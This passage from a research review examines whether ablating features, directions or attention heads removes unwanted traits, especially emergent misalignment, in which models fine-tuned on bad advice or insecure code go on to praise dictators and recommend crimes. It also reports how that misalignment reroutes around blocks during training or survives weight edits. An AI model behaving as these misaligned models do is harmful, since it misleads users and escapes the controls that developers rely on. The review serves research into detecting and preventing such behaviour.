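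A single feature can also do different things in different texts. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in many contexts and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. Few features had a consistent effect. Inconsistent effects make sense for a feature that helps the model copy, because the word it promotes depends on the prompt. A developer who checks a deletion on a few prompts may therefore learn little about what it does on others.

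Ablating a group of features does not always have a large effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B's true/false answers after telling the model to answer deceptively. They used a probe, a simple detector that reads from a model's activity whether a statement is true. Some features mattered both to the probe and, according to a sensitivity calculation, to the model's answer. Ablating 16 of these shared features changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. A feature that reveals what a model is representing may therefore have little effect on what the model says.

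The model still answered every question with "True" or "False", so the ablation had not broken it. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changes went from "True" to "False", which suggests the shared features carried evidence in favour of "True". Adding more features to the ablation strengthened the effect up to about 96 features. Beyond that, the effect shrank because some of the additional features pushed the answers the other way.

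In the same model, Ahmad and colleagues found two neurons that carried more than half of the true/false verdict. It is hard to tell from this whether neurons are a better target than features, because the two studies used different measures. Tiwari and colleagues counted changed answers, while Ahmad and colleagues measured support for the right answer, which can fall by half without changing the answer. The features also came from layer 20, and the neurons from layers 28 and 33.

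### Feature splitting and differences between autoencoders

Deleting one feature may fail to erase a behaviour because the autoencoder has divided one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. A small autoencoder might have a single feature for cabin windows, while a larger one might have a separate feature for the windows of each kind of aircraft. In the autoencoder that Sharma trained, one feature responded mainly to the windows of business jets and another mainly to those of commercial airliners. Someone who deleted only the business-jet feature to make the network ignore windows would leave the airliner feature in place. In a language model, a feature for toxic chemicals might split in the same way into features for particular substances.

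Features also depend partly on chance. An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, and many different dictionaries of features can rebuild a model's activity about equally well. The training procedure doesn't favour the dictionary that best matches how the model works.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much this matters for ablation in two networks that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each setting, Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer with different random seeds, then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another so that their directions matched as closely as possible overall. Li ablated the two features in a pair separately and compared how the network's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the first change.

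Between 12 and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed, so the matching was far better than chance. In the setting where only 12% passed, the five autoencoders were almost equally accurate, each leaving 10.4 to 10.5% of the variation in the layer's activity unexplained. Two autoencoders can therefore describe a layer equally well even though deleting their matching features has different effects. In one layer of DINOv2, doubling the size of the autoencoders from 3,072 to 6,144 features reduced the share of pairs that passed from 70 to 41%.

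Feature splitting does not seem to explain most of these failures. If a feature in one autoencoder had split into a handful of features in another, ablating that handful should have had the same effect. Li tried combinations of up to eight features. With the smaller autoencoders for that layer of DINOv2, 1,795 of 2,560 combinations passed, compared with 1,790 single partners. A weighted mixture of all the features in the other autoencoder raised the number only to 1,852.

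These percentages may not hold for language models, but developers could run the same test on them by training a second autoencoder from a different random start, ablating the matching features and seeing whether the same behaviour disappears. Li also found a check that needs less compute, which compares what the two features add to the layer itself without running the rest of the network. It wrongly predicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first round of tests.

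## Removing a fine-tuned trait after training

When fine-tuning has given a model an unwanted trait, a developer can usually still run the earlier version and compare the two. Researchers can't make this comparison for most behaviours. For example, nobody has a copy of GPT-2 Small that lacks only the ability to copy names. Deleting one neuron or feature should therefore be most likely to erase a learned behaviour when fine-tuning has recently added it.

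### Emergent misalignment as a test case

The best-studied trait of this kind is emergent misalignment. In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that such a model praises dictators and recommends crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Most of this broad misbehaviour disappeared when Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so it apparently depended more on what the examples implied about their author's intentions than on the code itself.

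To measure the trait, researchers ask a model open questions and have a second model grade each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. Percentages can therefore be compared within a study but not between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

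Emergent misalignment is a disposition, because models can already produce misaligned answers before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to act evil, without fine-tuning them. Their answers averaged 50 out of 100 for evilness, compared with 28 after the same models were fine-tuned on insecure code. An ablation that removes emergent misalignment would therefore not show that ablation can delete knowledge.

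The trait is also less stable than commonly thought. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that both the misalignment and its repair were highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping fine-tuning early prevented misalignment from insecure code but not from bad medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and was inseparable from learning the task. Bad advice is therefore the more robust test case, and most of the ablation experiments use it. The bad-advice datasets come from a team led by Edward Turner and cover medicine, personal finance and extreme sports.

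### The early hope of a single control

In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several fine-tuned models by subtracting the average activity on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Models trained on different bad advice had nearly the same direction. According to Li and colleagues, most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. Soligo's team also suppressed misalignment in one model with a direction taken from another, which suggested that deleting a single direction might work for all of them.

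Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reached a similar result at OpenAI with a sparse autoencoder. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment.

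Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens an unpleasant persona because such a character would probably give that advice, and the model takes on the character's other traits too.

Their results already gave reasons to doubt that deleting the toxic persona would be enough. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment, and several of them related to sarcasm. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which a sarcasm feature could cause. Different training data activated different mixtures of the ten, and the insecure-code model had the most unusual mixture. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in four other models. Most of the change was in a small fraction of the features. But these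 included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity became weaker.

Steering by subtracting a feature is also a stronger intervention than deleting it. Deletion sets the feature's activity to zero, while steering can push it well below zero, past the neutral point in the dose formula. Steering could therefore counteract misalignment that reaches the answer by other routes. The steering result shows that the feature can control the trait, but not that the trait depends on it.

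A little more training worked at least as well as steering. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 small steps, and its misalignment fell to 0.1%. Training it on good health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues that supports this. After harmless fine-tuning, general tests no longer detected the misalignment, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training data.

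### Projecting out a persona subspace

Nadaf's study tested deleting the same target both during and after fine-tuning. It used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 48 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers.

Nadaf chose the target before fine-tuning anything. The model first wrote an answer under neutral instructions. It then processed that answer twice, once after a description of the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the writer as carefully cautious. The answer was the same both times, so any difference in the model's activity over its words came from the description. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and the four subjects gave similar subspaces, with an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Nadaf used these differences to build the persona subspace,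 which has up to four directions at each of three layers.

To ablate a subspace, the experimenter subtracts the part of the stream that lies within it, an operation called projecting it out. If *h* is the stream at one layer and the columns of *Q* are the axes of the subspace, the projection replaces *h* with

*h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*.

If a stream had two numbers, (3, 4), projecting out the first axis would leave (0, 4). Nadaf projected out the subspace in the same way on every run of the model throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice, then switched the projection off before testing. The test therefore measured what the weights had learned while the subspace was removed.

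| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with a random subspace or direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | – |
| Projecting the subspace out during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Projecting it out of a finished model (27.9% before) | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Adding its main direction to the original model, at the highest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% | 0.0% |

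When Nadaf removed the subspace throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers in 2,100 attempts across three training runs. The result held through a second pass over the data. In another team's experiment, a softer penalty on selected features had failed by that point. The result also held when Nadaf first removed the subspace's overlap with the direction that represents the model's ordinary assistant character.

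But the projection also kept the model from learning the intended behaviour, which was to give reckless financial advice when the question called for it. The model did this 90.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and never after fine-tuning with the projection. Nadaf had required a loss of no more than 5 percentage points. Reckless financial advice may be part of the same disposition as the broad misalignment, in which case no method could remove one and keep the other.

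The measurements also make the loss hard to interpret. Nadaf judged both behaviours from the same alignment grades, so anything that makes all answers look more aligned must lower both scores. The projection might have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, or the fine-tuning might have failed to teach the bad advice. A harmless fine-tune kept all of its trained behaviour under the same projection, but its score came from the same grades, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because it had the same number of directions but carried much less of the model's normal activity, so projecting it out disturbed the model less.

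Applying the projection after training removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%). The subspace seems necessary for the trait to form, at least under this training recipe, but much of the trait can appear without it once training is over. Nadaf suggests that the trait may affect the answers by other routes, or that projecting out a few directions at three layers may be too weak an ablation. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

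*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides some evidence for the second. The experiment used the larger Qwen2.5-32B, trained on bad medical advice, and extracted the direction from that model's own misaligned and aligned answers. Ablating the direction across one band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while a random ablation left them near 22%. Ablating it at every layer cut them to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent. Some of that further drop may come from the loss of coherence, because the measure counts incoherent answers as not misaligned. Even so, part of what survives a narrow ablation is probably the same signal at layers that were not ablated.

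The weight changes in that model were also spread out. Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt the fine-tuned model using only the strongest directions of its weight change, and found that misalignment returned gradually as they included more directions. This fine-tuning adjusted every weight, and a low-rank adapter might concentrate the change more.

### Three edits to the weights

Projecting a direction out of a model's activity requires extra code on every run, and anyone who has the weights can leave that code out. A developer who releases a model would therefore prefer to edit the weights. Nadaf tried three such edits. Each changed the weights through which attention heads and neurons write to the residual stream, to try to stop them from writing along persona directions.

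Nadaf scored the edits by comparing the probabilities the model gave to prepared misaligned and aligned answers. This method is more sensitive than grading, but it does not show how an edited model would behave in conversation.

The first edit tested whether the disposition could be separated from the ability to portray a bad character, such as a villain in a story. Nadaf took a direction associated with a misaligned assistant, removed the part it shared with portraying bad characters, and deleted the rest from six weight matrices of the original model. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 units of log-probability, and the ability to portray bad characters fell by 0.46. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, so there was no evidence that the edit selectively removed the disposition.

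Only the second edit was performed on models that were already misaligned. Nadaf deleted the part of the weight change that lay in the persona subspace, only about 0.3% of the total, from each of three fine-tuned models. The deletion never reduced the broad misalignment reliably more than the trained behaviour, and in at least one model it reduced the trained behaviour more.

Nadaf also tested whether the third edit removed what produces the trait or only suppressed the trait. Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from six weight tables of the original model, two at each of the three layers, then added the persona direction back to the residual stream in increasing doses, without any training. If the edit had removed what produces the trait, bringing out the trait should take a larger dose, and each increase should have less effect. If the edit had only suppressed the trait, the usual dose should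 still work.

The preference for misaligned answers crossed the threshold at the same dose in the edited and unedited models: 0.15, or 15% of the stream's typical size. The edited model was slightly more responsive, with the preference rising 1.21 times as much per unit of dose. Adding a random direction never brought the preference to the threshold. Nadaf also extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model to check whether it had moved. About 97% of the new subspace lay inside the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

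The 97% means that the model's activity still carried the same directions after the edit. The model had not regrown the subspace, because nobody trained it after the edit. Nadaf edited only six of the model's 96 tables of this kind, and the rest could keep writing along the persona directions. This is a remnant in the sense used earlier, much like the Mauthner cell's axon after the cell body is lost.

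The dose result is weaker evidence than the 97% result. The edit stopped some tables from writing the persona signal, but the test then added that signal directly. Later layers could still respond to it, so the same dose might have worked even if Nadaf had stopped every table from writing it. Retraining the model on bad advice would be a fairer test.

Nadaf also checked whether a trigger in the prompt could bring the trait back without any added dose. The edited model's preference for misaligned answers rose, and it crossed the threshold according to the study's main text but not according to its appendix.

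Nadaf gives a further reason not to treat the three failures as proof of redundancy. All three edits relied on the assumption that a direction that matters in a model's activity is also the right one to delete from its weight tables. But results from an earlier version of the set-up suggested that, in the weight tables, the persona subspace overlaps with the misalignment direction about as little as a random subspace would. In a related experiment that supports this, Nadaf stopped the weights from changing along the persona subspace during fine-tuning, and 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

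Nadaf compared the weight changes of three misaligned models and found eight shared directions. In a new fine-tune, these eight accounted for 17.1% of the weight change, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. Blocking them during training reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 units, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. However, the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model lost much of its ability to portray bad characters. Deleting these directions from a finished model is the most promising weight edit, but Nadaf did not test it.

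### Whether one target fits every fine-tune

Soligo's team found almost the same direction in every model they compared, but the training sets had a similar format, in which a person asks for advice and receives a bad answer. Li and colleagues tested whether the similarity extends to other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, the directions from medical and financial fine-tunes had an average similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04, meaning they were nearly at right angles.

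The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A developer who reused a direction that had worked on another fine-tune could therefore have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

Li and colleagues do not explain the increase. Two directions at right angles share no component, so ablating the insecure-code direction should leave the medical model's misalignment roughly unchanged. Perhaps that direction also carried activity that held misalignment back in the medical model, like the counterweights described earlier. Li and colleagues did not ablate a random direction for comparison, so the increase might also be a side effect of disturbing the model. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated an insecure-code direction in their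 medical model, the misalignment persisted, but they report no comparable rise.

The format of the data seems to explain much of the difference between directions. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. In a Qwen model, the direction from the original medical data had a similarity of 0.46 with the direction from the same advice written as code. Changing the format also cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

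Even the similarity among advice datasets may be partly an artifact. Some directions in a model's activity vary strongly whatever the text is about, which can make unrelated directions look alike. When Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, the similarity between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The strongest remaining similarity, between code and medicine, was 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for repeated fine-tunes on the same code data. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace in which each dataset has a largely separate direction.

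Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they transferred the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the residual stream toward misalignment. They ranked 368 heads this way and kept the top five.

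Three heads appeared in the top five of all three fine-tunes. Two random sets of five would have even one head in common only about once in 15 comparisons, so this is far beyond chance. Haseeb and Tahir then let each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the output of its five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | After replacing its top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
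|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and their figures are averages over ten different sets. The answers did not become less coherent, and scores on a short mathematics test changed by at most one question out of 30. Five heads thus accounted for about three quarters of the misalignment in two of the models and about two fifths in the third. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only nine questions, each asked 16 times.

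The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how this changed the receiving model's preference for prepared misaligned answers. The transplants reproduced between 59 and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads, and the transplant from the medical model to the financial one was the weakest.

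This agreement seems to conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that the financial and sports directions have little in common after correction. The difference in model size might explain the conflict, but the results could also both be right if the same heads carry different signals. A developer could then look for the trait in the same heads each time, but would still need to work out from each model what to remove. All three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets use the advice format, so their result doesn't show that an insecure-code model would depend on the same heads.

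Replacing heads in this way requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one. It is useful for locating a trait, but a developer who wanted to keep nothing from the fine-tuning could use the original model instead.

### Several routes or the wrong target

The Olmo result suggests that the borrowed direction was the wrong target. Ablating the medical model's own direction removed about 70% of its misalignment, so the trait was vulnerable to the loss of a single direction. Nadaf's weight edits also seem badly targeted. The second deleted only a small part of the weight change, and the third left most of the relevant tables unchanged. Both the Olmo and Nadaf results can be explained without assuming that the model has a backup, although neither rules one out.

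Ablations that did hit the trait are better evidence for several routes. Some of the misalignment remained even when researchers had chosen the target from the fine-tuned model or had already tested it successfully on that model. The share that remained ranged from about a seventh, after Drake and Eberstadt's ablation at every layer, to nearly two thirds, after Nadaf's projection on a finished model. New learning played no part. Self-repair by later layers could account for some of what remained, but none of these studies measured how much. The rest must come from remnants of the same signal or from separate routes, and the evidence suggests both. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation at every layer left much less misalignment than their ablation of one band of layers, as expected if remnants matter. Wang and colleagues' ten features are more like separate routes, because they promote different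 kinds of bad answer.

A greedy search like the one Mueller suggests could help separate the two. After ablating the model's own direction at every layer, the experimenter would extract a new direction from the remaining misaligned answers and ablate that too. If the misalignment disappeared after two or three rounds while the answers stayed coherent, the trait would depend on a small group of directions, which a developer could delete together. If every round found another direction with a similar effect, deleting them one by one would be impractical.

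## Blocking features while a model is being fine-tuned

A developer who fine-tunes a model can try to prevent an unwanted trait by stopping the model from relying on certain features while it learns. This is a stricter test of whether those features are necessary than ablating them in a finished model, because a model in training can learn a new route to the trait, while a finished model has fixed weights and can use only the routes it already has. If the trait still does not form, the developer can release the model without any extra code, because the block is needed only during training.

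### How BLOCK-EM chooses and blocks features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment this way. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small 32-layer open-weight model from Meta, and a sparse autoencoder that describes the output of layer 20 with about 131,000 features.

They began by letting the misalignment happen. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, so that they had an original model and a misaligned one to compare. Then they narrowed down the features:

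1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They kept the 250 features whose average activity had risen most after fine-tuning and the 250 whose activity had fallen most.
2. They steered with each of these features separately. If a feature controls misalignment, pushing it in the bad direction should induce misalignment in the original model, and pushing it back should repair the misaligned one. They kept up to 80 features with the strongest effects.
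3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining feature, and measured how far it could change misalignment before more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They kept the best 20.

The steering tests matter because a feature can change during fine-tuning without influencing the model's behaviour. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu skipped these tests and blocked the 20 features that had changed most, misalignment fell much less. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce it.

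They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it again with a penalty on the chosen features. Training normally reduces one number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training examples. BLOCK-EM adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + β × blocking loss

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. To compute the blocking loss, the researchers ran the model in training and a frozen copy of the original on the same text. Let *z* be a feature's activation in the model in training and *z*₀ its activation in the frozen copy. If the feature had risen with misalignment, its penalty at each token is

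max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

and if it had fallen, the penalty is

max(0, *z*₀ − *z*)².

The blocking loss is the sum of these penalties over the 20 features, averaged over the tokens of the training answers.

Suppose a feature that rises with misalignment has an activation of 2 in the original model. The penalty is 9 if fine-tuning raises the activation to 5, and zero if fine-tuning lowers it to 1. The model can still use the feature as much as it did before and change every other feature freely.

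### Results after one pass through the data

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 prompts not used to choose the features. After one pass through the financial advice, the model trained without a penalty gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21%. A strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. When the researchers trained only the layers up to layer 20 and froze the rest, the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

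Blocking the features found with financial advice also worked with other training data. At a strength of 13,000, it reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.1% of its former level. If a model had given misaligned answers 40% of the time and succeeded at its task 90% of the time, these average changes would lower those rates to about 3% and 86%. Two other models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, gave similar results with their own sets of features.

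The model was being trained to give bad advice, so it had to learn to mislead people about one subject without becoming misaligned in general. Nadaf's projection had prevented both, so it was unclear whether any method could prevent only the general misalignment. BLOCK-EM suggests that a method can, at least for one epoch. Its evidence on this point is also clearer, because the judges graded bad advice and general misalignment on separate scales.

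No single feature accounted for the effect. As the researchers increased the number of blocked features from 1 to 20, misalignment kept falling, with a sharp drop at about 13. They then blocked only the three features they had added in going from 10 to 13, which had little effect. The drop therefore came from blocking enough features together, much as in the earlier example of three units that add up to a total.

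BLOCK-EM also preserved more of the trained task than several other methods did for a similar reduction in misalignment, including inoculation prompting and steering the finished model away from misalignment every time it runs. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds instructions to the training examples that explicitly ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn to produce it unasked.

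### Why the misalignment came back

The block did not last. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With a strength of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs, not far below the 40% that the model had reached after one epoch without any penalty. (The longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule, so the comparison is rough.)

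The blocking loss stayed near zero throughout the longer training, so the blocked features had not become active again. Something else must have produced the misaligned answers, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations.

**The features may have changed meaning.** The autoencoder describes the model as it was before fine-tuning. If training changed what a feature stands for, the penalty would suppress a feature that no longer had anything to do with misalignment. The researchers thought this unlikely, because earlier work had found that features usually keep their function during fine-tuning. They also checked that the autoencoder could still rebuild layer 20's activity accurately, but this is a weak test because it could do so even if some features had taken on new roles. A more direct test would be to steer the model with the original 20 features after the misalignment returned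 and see whether they still had the same effect.

**The misalignment could return without any learning in the later layers.** The penalty acts on layer 20, so it affects only the weights up to that layer. The 12 layers above it might have learned to produce misaligned answers from harmless-looking activity. The researchers froze those layers and repeated the longer training, and the misalignment still returned.

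They also used activation patching, which replaces part of one model's activity with the corresponding activity from another. While the model whose misalignment had returned wrote its answers, they replaced layer 20's output at every new token with the original model's output. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers still had their new weights, so those weights could not produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20 or below. In another test, the researchers patched only the activity on the prompt. Patching layers below layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layers above it.

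**Other features in the same layer may have taken over.** Patching replaces the layer's entire output, so it shows that the signal passed through layer 20 but not which features carried it. To look for those features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search, this time comparing the original model with the one whose misalignment had returned. They found 20 new features that could control misalignment, though less strongly. The misalignment a feature could induce plus the misalignment it could repair averaged 14 percentage points for the new features, compared with 24 for the original ones.

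The researchers then blocked new and old features together, 100 in all. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 at every stage of the longer training and at every penalty strength they compared. They describe this as partially restoring the blocking effect. It doesn't prove that the new features caused the improvement, because the enlarged set was five times as large and larger sets generally suppressed misalignment more. Blocking 100 features from the first search alone would have been a useful comparison.

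Even so, the evidence best fits a takeover by other features. This is rerouting, in which a model learns a new internal path to a behaviour after the old one has been blocked. Part of each feature's score came from steering the original model, so training may have strengthened weak paths that already existed, which is easier than creating new ones.

Nadaf describes a similar result from researchers led by Runjin Chen, who penalised changes along a single direction that represented a personality trait. The model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's own projection still worked after a second epoch, perhaps because completely removing a subspace makes rerouting harder than a penalty does. However, the projection also blocked the task the model was being trained on.

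A developer could try to stop training before the misalignment returns. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually master the task before they become misaligned, and that in most cases early stopping kept more than 90% of task performance. But stopping early would not remove the weakness, because anyone who later fine-tuned the released model could continue training without the penalty.

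### Projecting directions out during training

In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed a stricter kind of block, called concept ablation fine-tuning. They compared a model before and after a harmful fine-tune and extracted directions from the difference, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. A person then judged what each direction stood for and picked out the unwanted ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model again while projecting those directions out, as Nadaf later did with the persona subspace.

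Drake and Eberstadt report that this method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised in programming, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Human judgement was essential because, as Nadaf recounts, projecting out the leading components without interpreting them removed the misalignment but also destroyed the model's ability to do the intended task. Casademunt and colleagues found that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well, so the method is mainly useful to someone who can't change the data.

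Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version with a single misalignment direction. They fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a low-rank adapter and projected the direction out at a band of late layers. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. These results come from a single training run. Insecure code made up 8.0% of the model's code, close to the 10.4% with the random projection. But the rate after ordinary fine-tuning seems to have been about 28%, so both projections may have weakened the trained skill.

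Why should blocking one direction help at all, if training can find others? Drake and Eberstadt's answer is that the misaligned persona is a shortcut. A low-rank adapter has little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it is easier to strengthen a persona that the model already has and that would write such code. Blocking the shortcut makes it worthwhile to learn the narrow skill instead. Two of their results support this:

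- Adapters with more room produced less broad misalignment. The rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and fine-tuning all the weights on the same data left it close to zero.
- Before fine-tuning, pushing the model's activity toward the persona reduced the loss on insecure code, and did so more than on secure code. After they had fine-tuned all the weights, the same push made almost no difference to the loss.

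On this account, whether a model reroutes depends on what else would reduce the loss. If a narrow solution is available, blocking the persona can make the model learn that solution instead. If the training data are close to the persona's usual behaviour, training will keep reinforcing something like the persona, and the model may come to represent it another way. That could explain why misalignment returned in BLOCK-EM, which trained mostly on bad advice. However, Drake and Eberstadt tested the shortcut mainly in one family of models, whose smaller members showed little misalignment from insecure code at any rank.

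### When steering away makes misalignment worse

Blocking a feature during training can also increase the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona, subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from the residual stream on every forward pass. The finished model gave misaligned answers 49.7% of the time on average, compared with 24.2% without steering. The rate rose by at least 23 percentage points in each of three training runs. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate, which was between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona.

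The likely reason is that training compensated for the subtraction. Suppose the model fits the bad advice best when its activity along the persona direction is 3. If the experimenter subtracts 4 on every run, the weights have to learn to produce 7 to end up at 3. Once the steering stops, nothing cancels the excess and the activity is 7. (These numbers are invented.)

The same reasoning explains preventative steering, a counterintuitive method introduced by Runjin Chen's team. The developer adds the unwanted direction during training. If the experimenter in the example adds 3 on every run, the weights do not need to produce any of that activity, and it drops back once the steering stops.

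Projection should not cause this compensation. It sets the activity along the direction to zero however much the weights produce, so producing more does not improve the fit. BLOCK-EM's penalty should not cause it either, because producing more of a blocked feature only increases the loss. With either method, the model can still use other directions.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude more broadly that removing a persona direction during training can help with insecure code but may be counterproductive with openly bad advice. Their evidence about bad advice comes from steering, which pushes the activity past zero, rather than from removal. Nadaf used projection, which does remove the activity, during training on openly bad advice, and it prevented misalignment. Whether a direction is subtracted or projected out may therefore matter more than the training data. The two experiments also differed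 in model size, in the number of directions and in whether all the weights were trainable. Projecting the direction out of Drake and Eberstadt's 7-billion-parameter model during the same medical fine-tune would help separate these possibilities.

### Ablating the same features at run time and during training

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between deleting features after training and blocking them during it. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on vulnerable code marked with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote vulnerable code in 76.7% of its answers, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before fine-tuning. The warnings gave almost no protection, and the model copied them into its answers along with the code.

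To find out how models represent such code, Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder for another small model, Gemma-2-2B, and picked four features that were more active when the model wrote vulnerable code. Clamping these features to zero at run time left the rate of vulnerable code unchanged at 88%. Clamping them during fine-tuning instead cut the rate to 0%, with only a modest loss on a standard programming test. Enkhbayar concluded that the learned behaviour was spread over many features, and that redundant circuits had compensated for the four missing ones at run time.

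That conclusion is premature, because the four features may have been the wrong ones. To guard against this, Enkhbayar used a statistical filter meant to screen out features linked to the behaviour by chance. Eleven of the 47 candidates passed, including the four. But the filter tests whether a feature's activity is reliably associated with vulnerable code, not whether the feature causes it.

Other details of the study make it more plausible that the four features were the wrong ones to block. Multiplying their activity by two or five had no significant effect either, although one would expect amplifying a feature that promotes vulnerable code to produce more of it. However, the rate was already 88%, which left little room for an increase. The four also did not include the feature Enkhbayar describes as the most prominent, which tracks patterns of code execution. Researchers detect compensation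 by measuring other parts of the model before and after clamping, which Enkhbayar did not do.

The success during training is hard to interpret too. Enkhbayar reports no comparison with clamping four random features during the same training, so the improvement might have come from the training itself. The 0% rate is also lower than the Llama model's 16.7% before it was trained on any of the vulnerable code, which suggests that the procedure did more than prevent the model from learning one behaviour.

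The behaviour was easier to suppress than the clamping result implies. Telling the model in its instructions that its training might be compromised also brought the rate to 0%. Enkhbayar considers this impractical because the developer must already know about the problem, but it shows that a change at run time can stop the behaviour without retraining.

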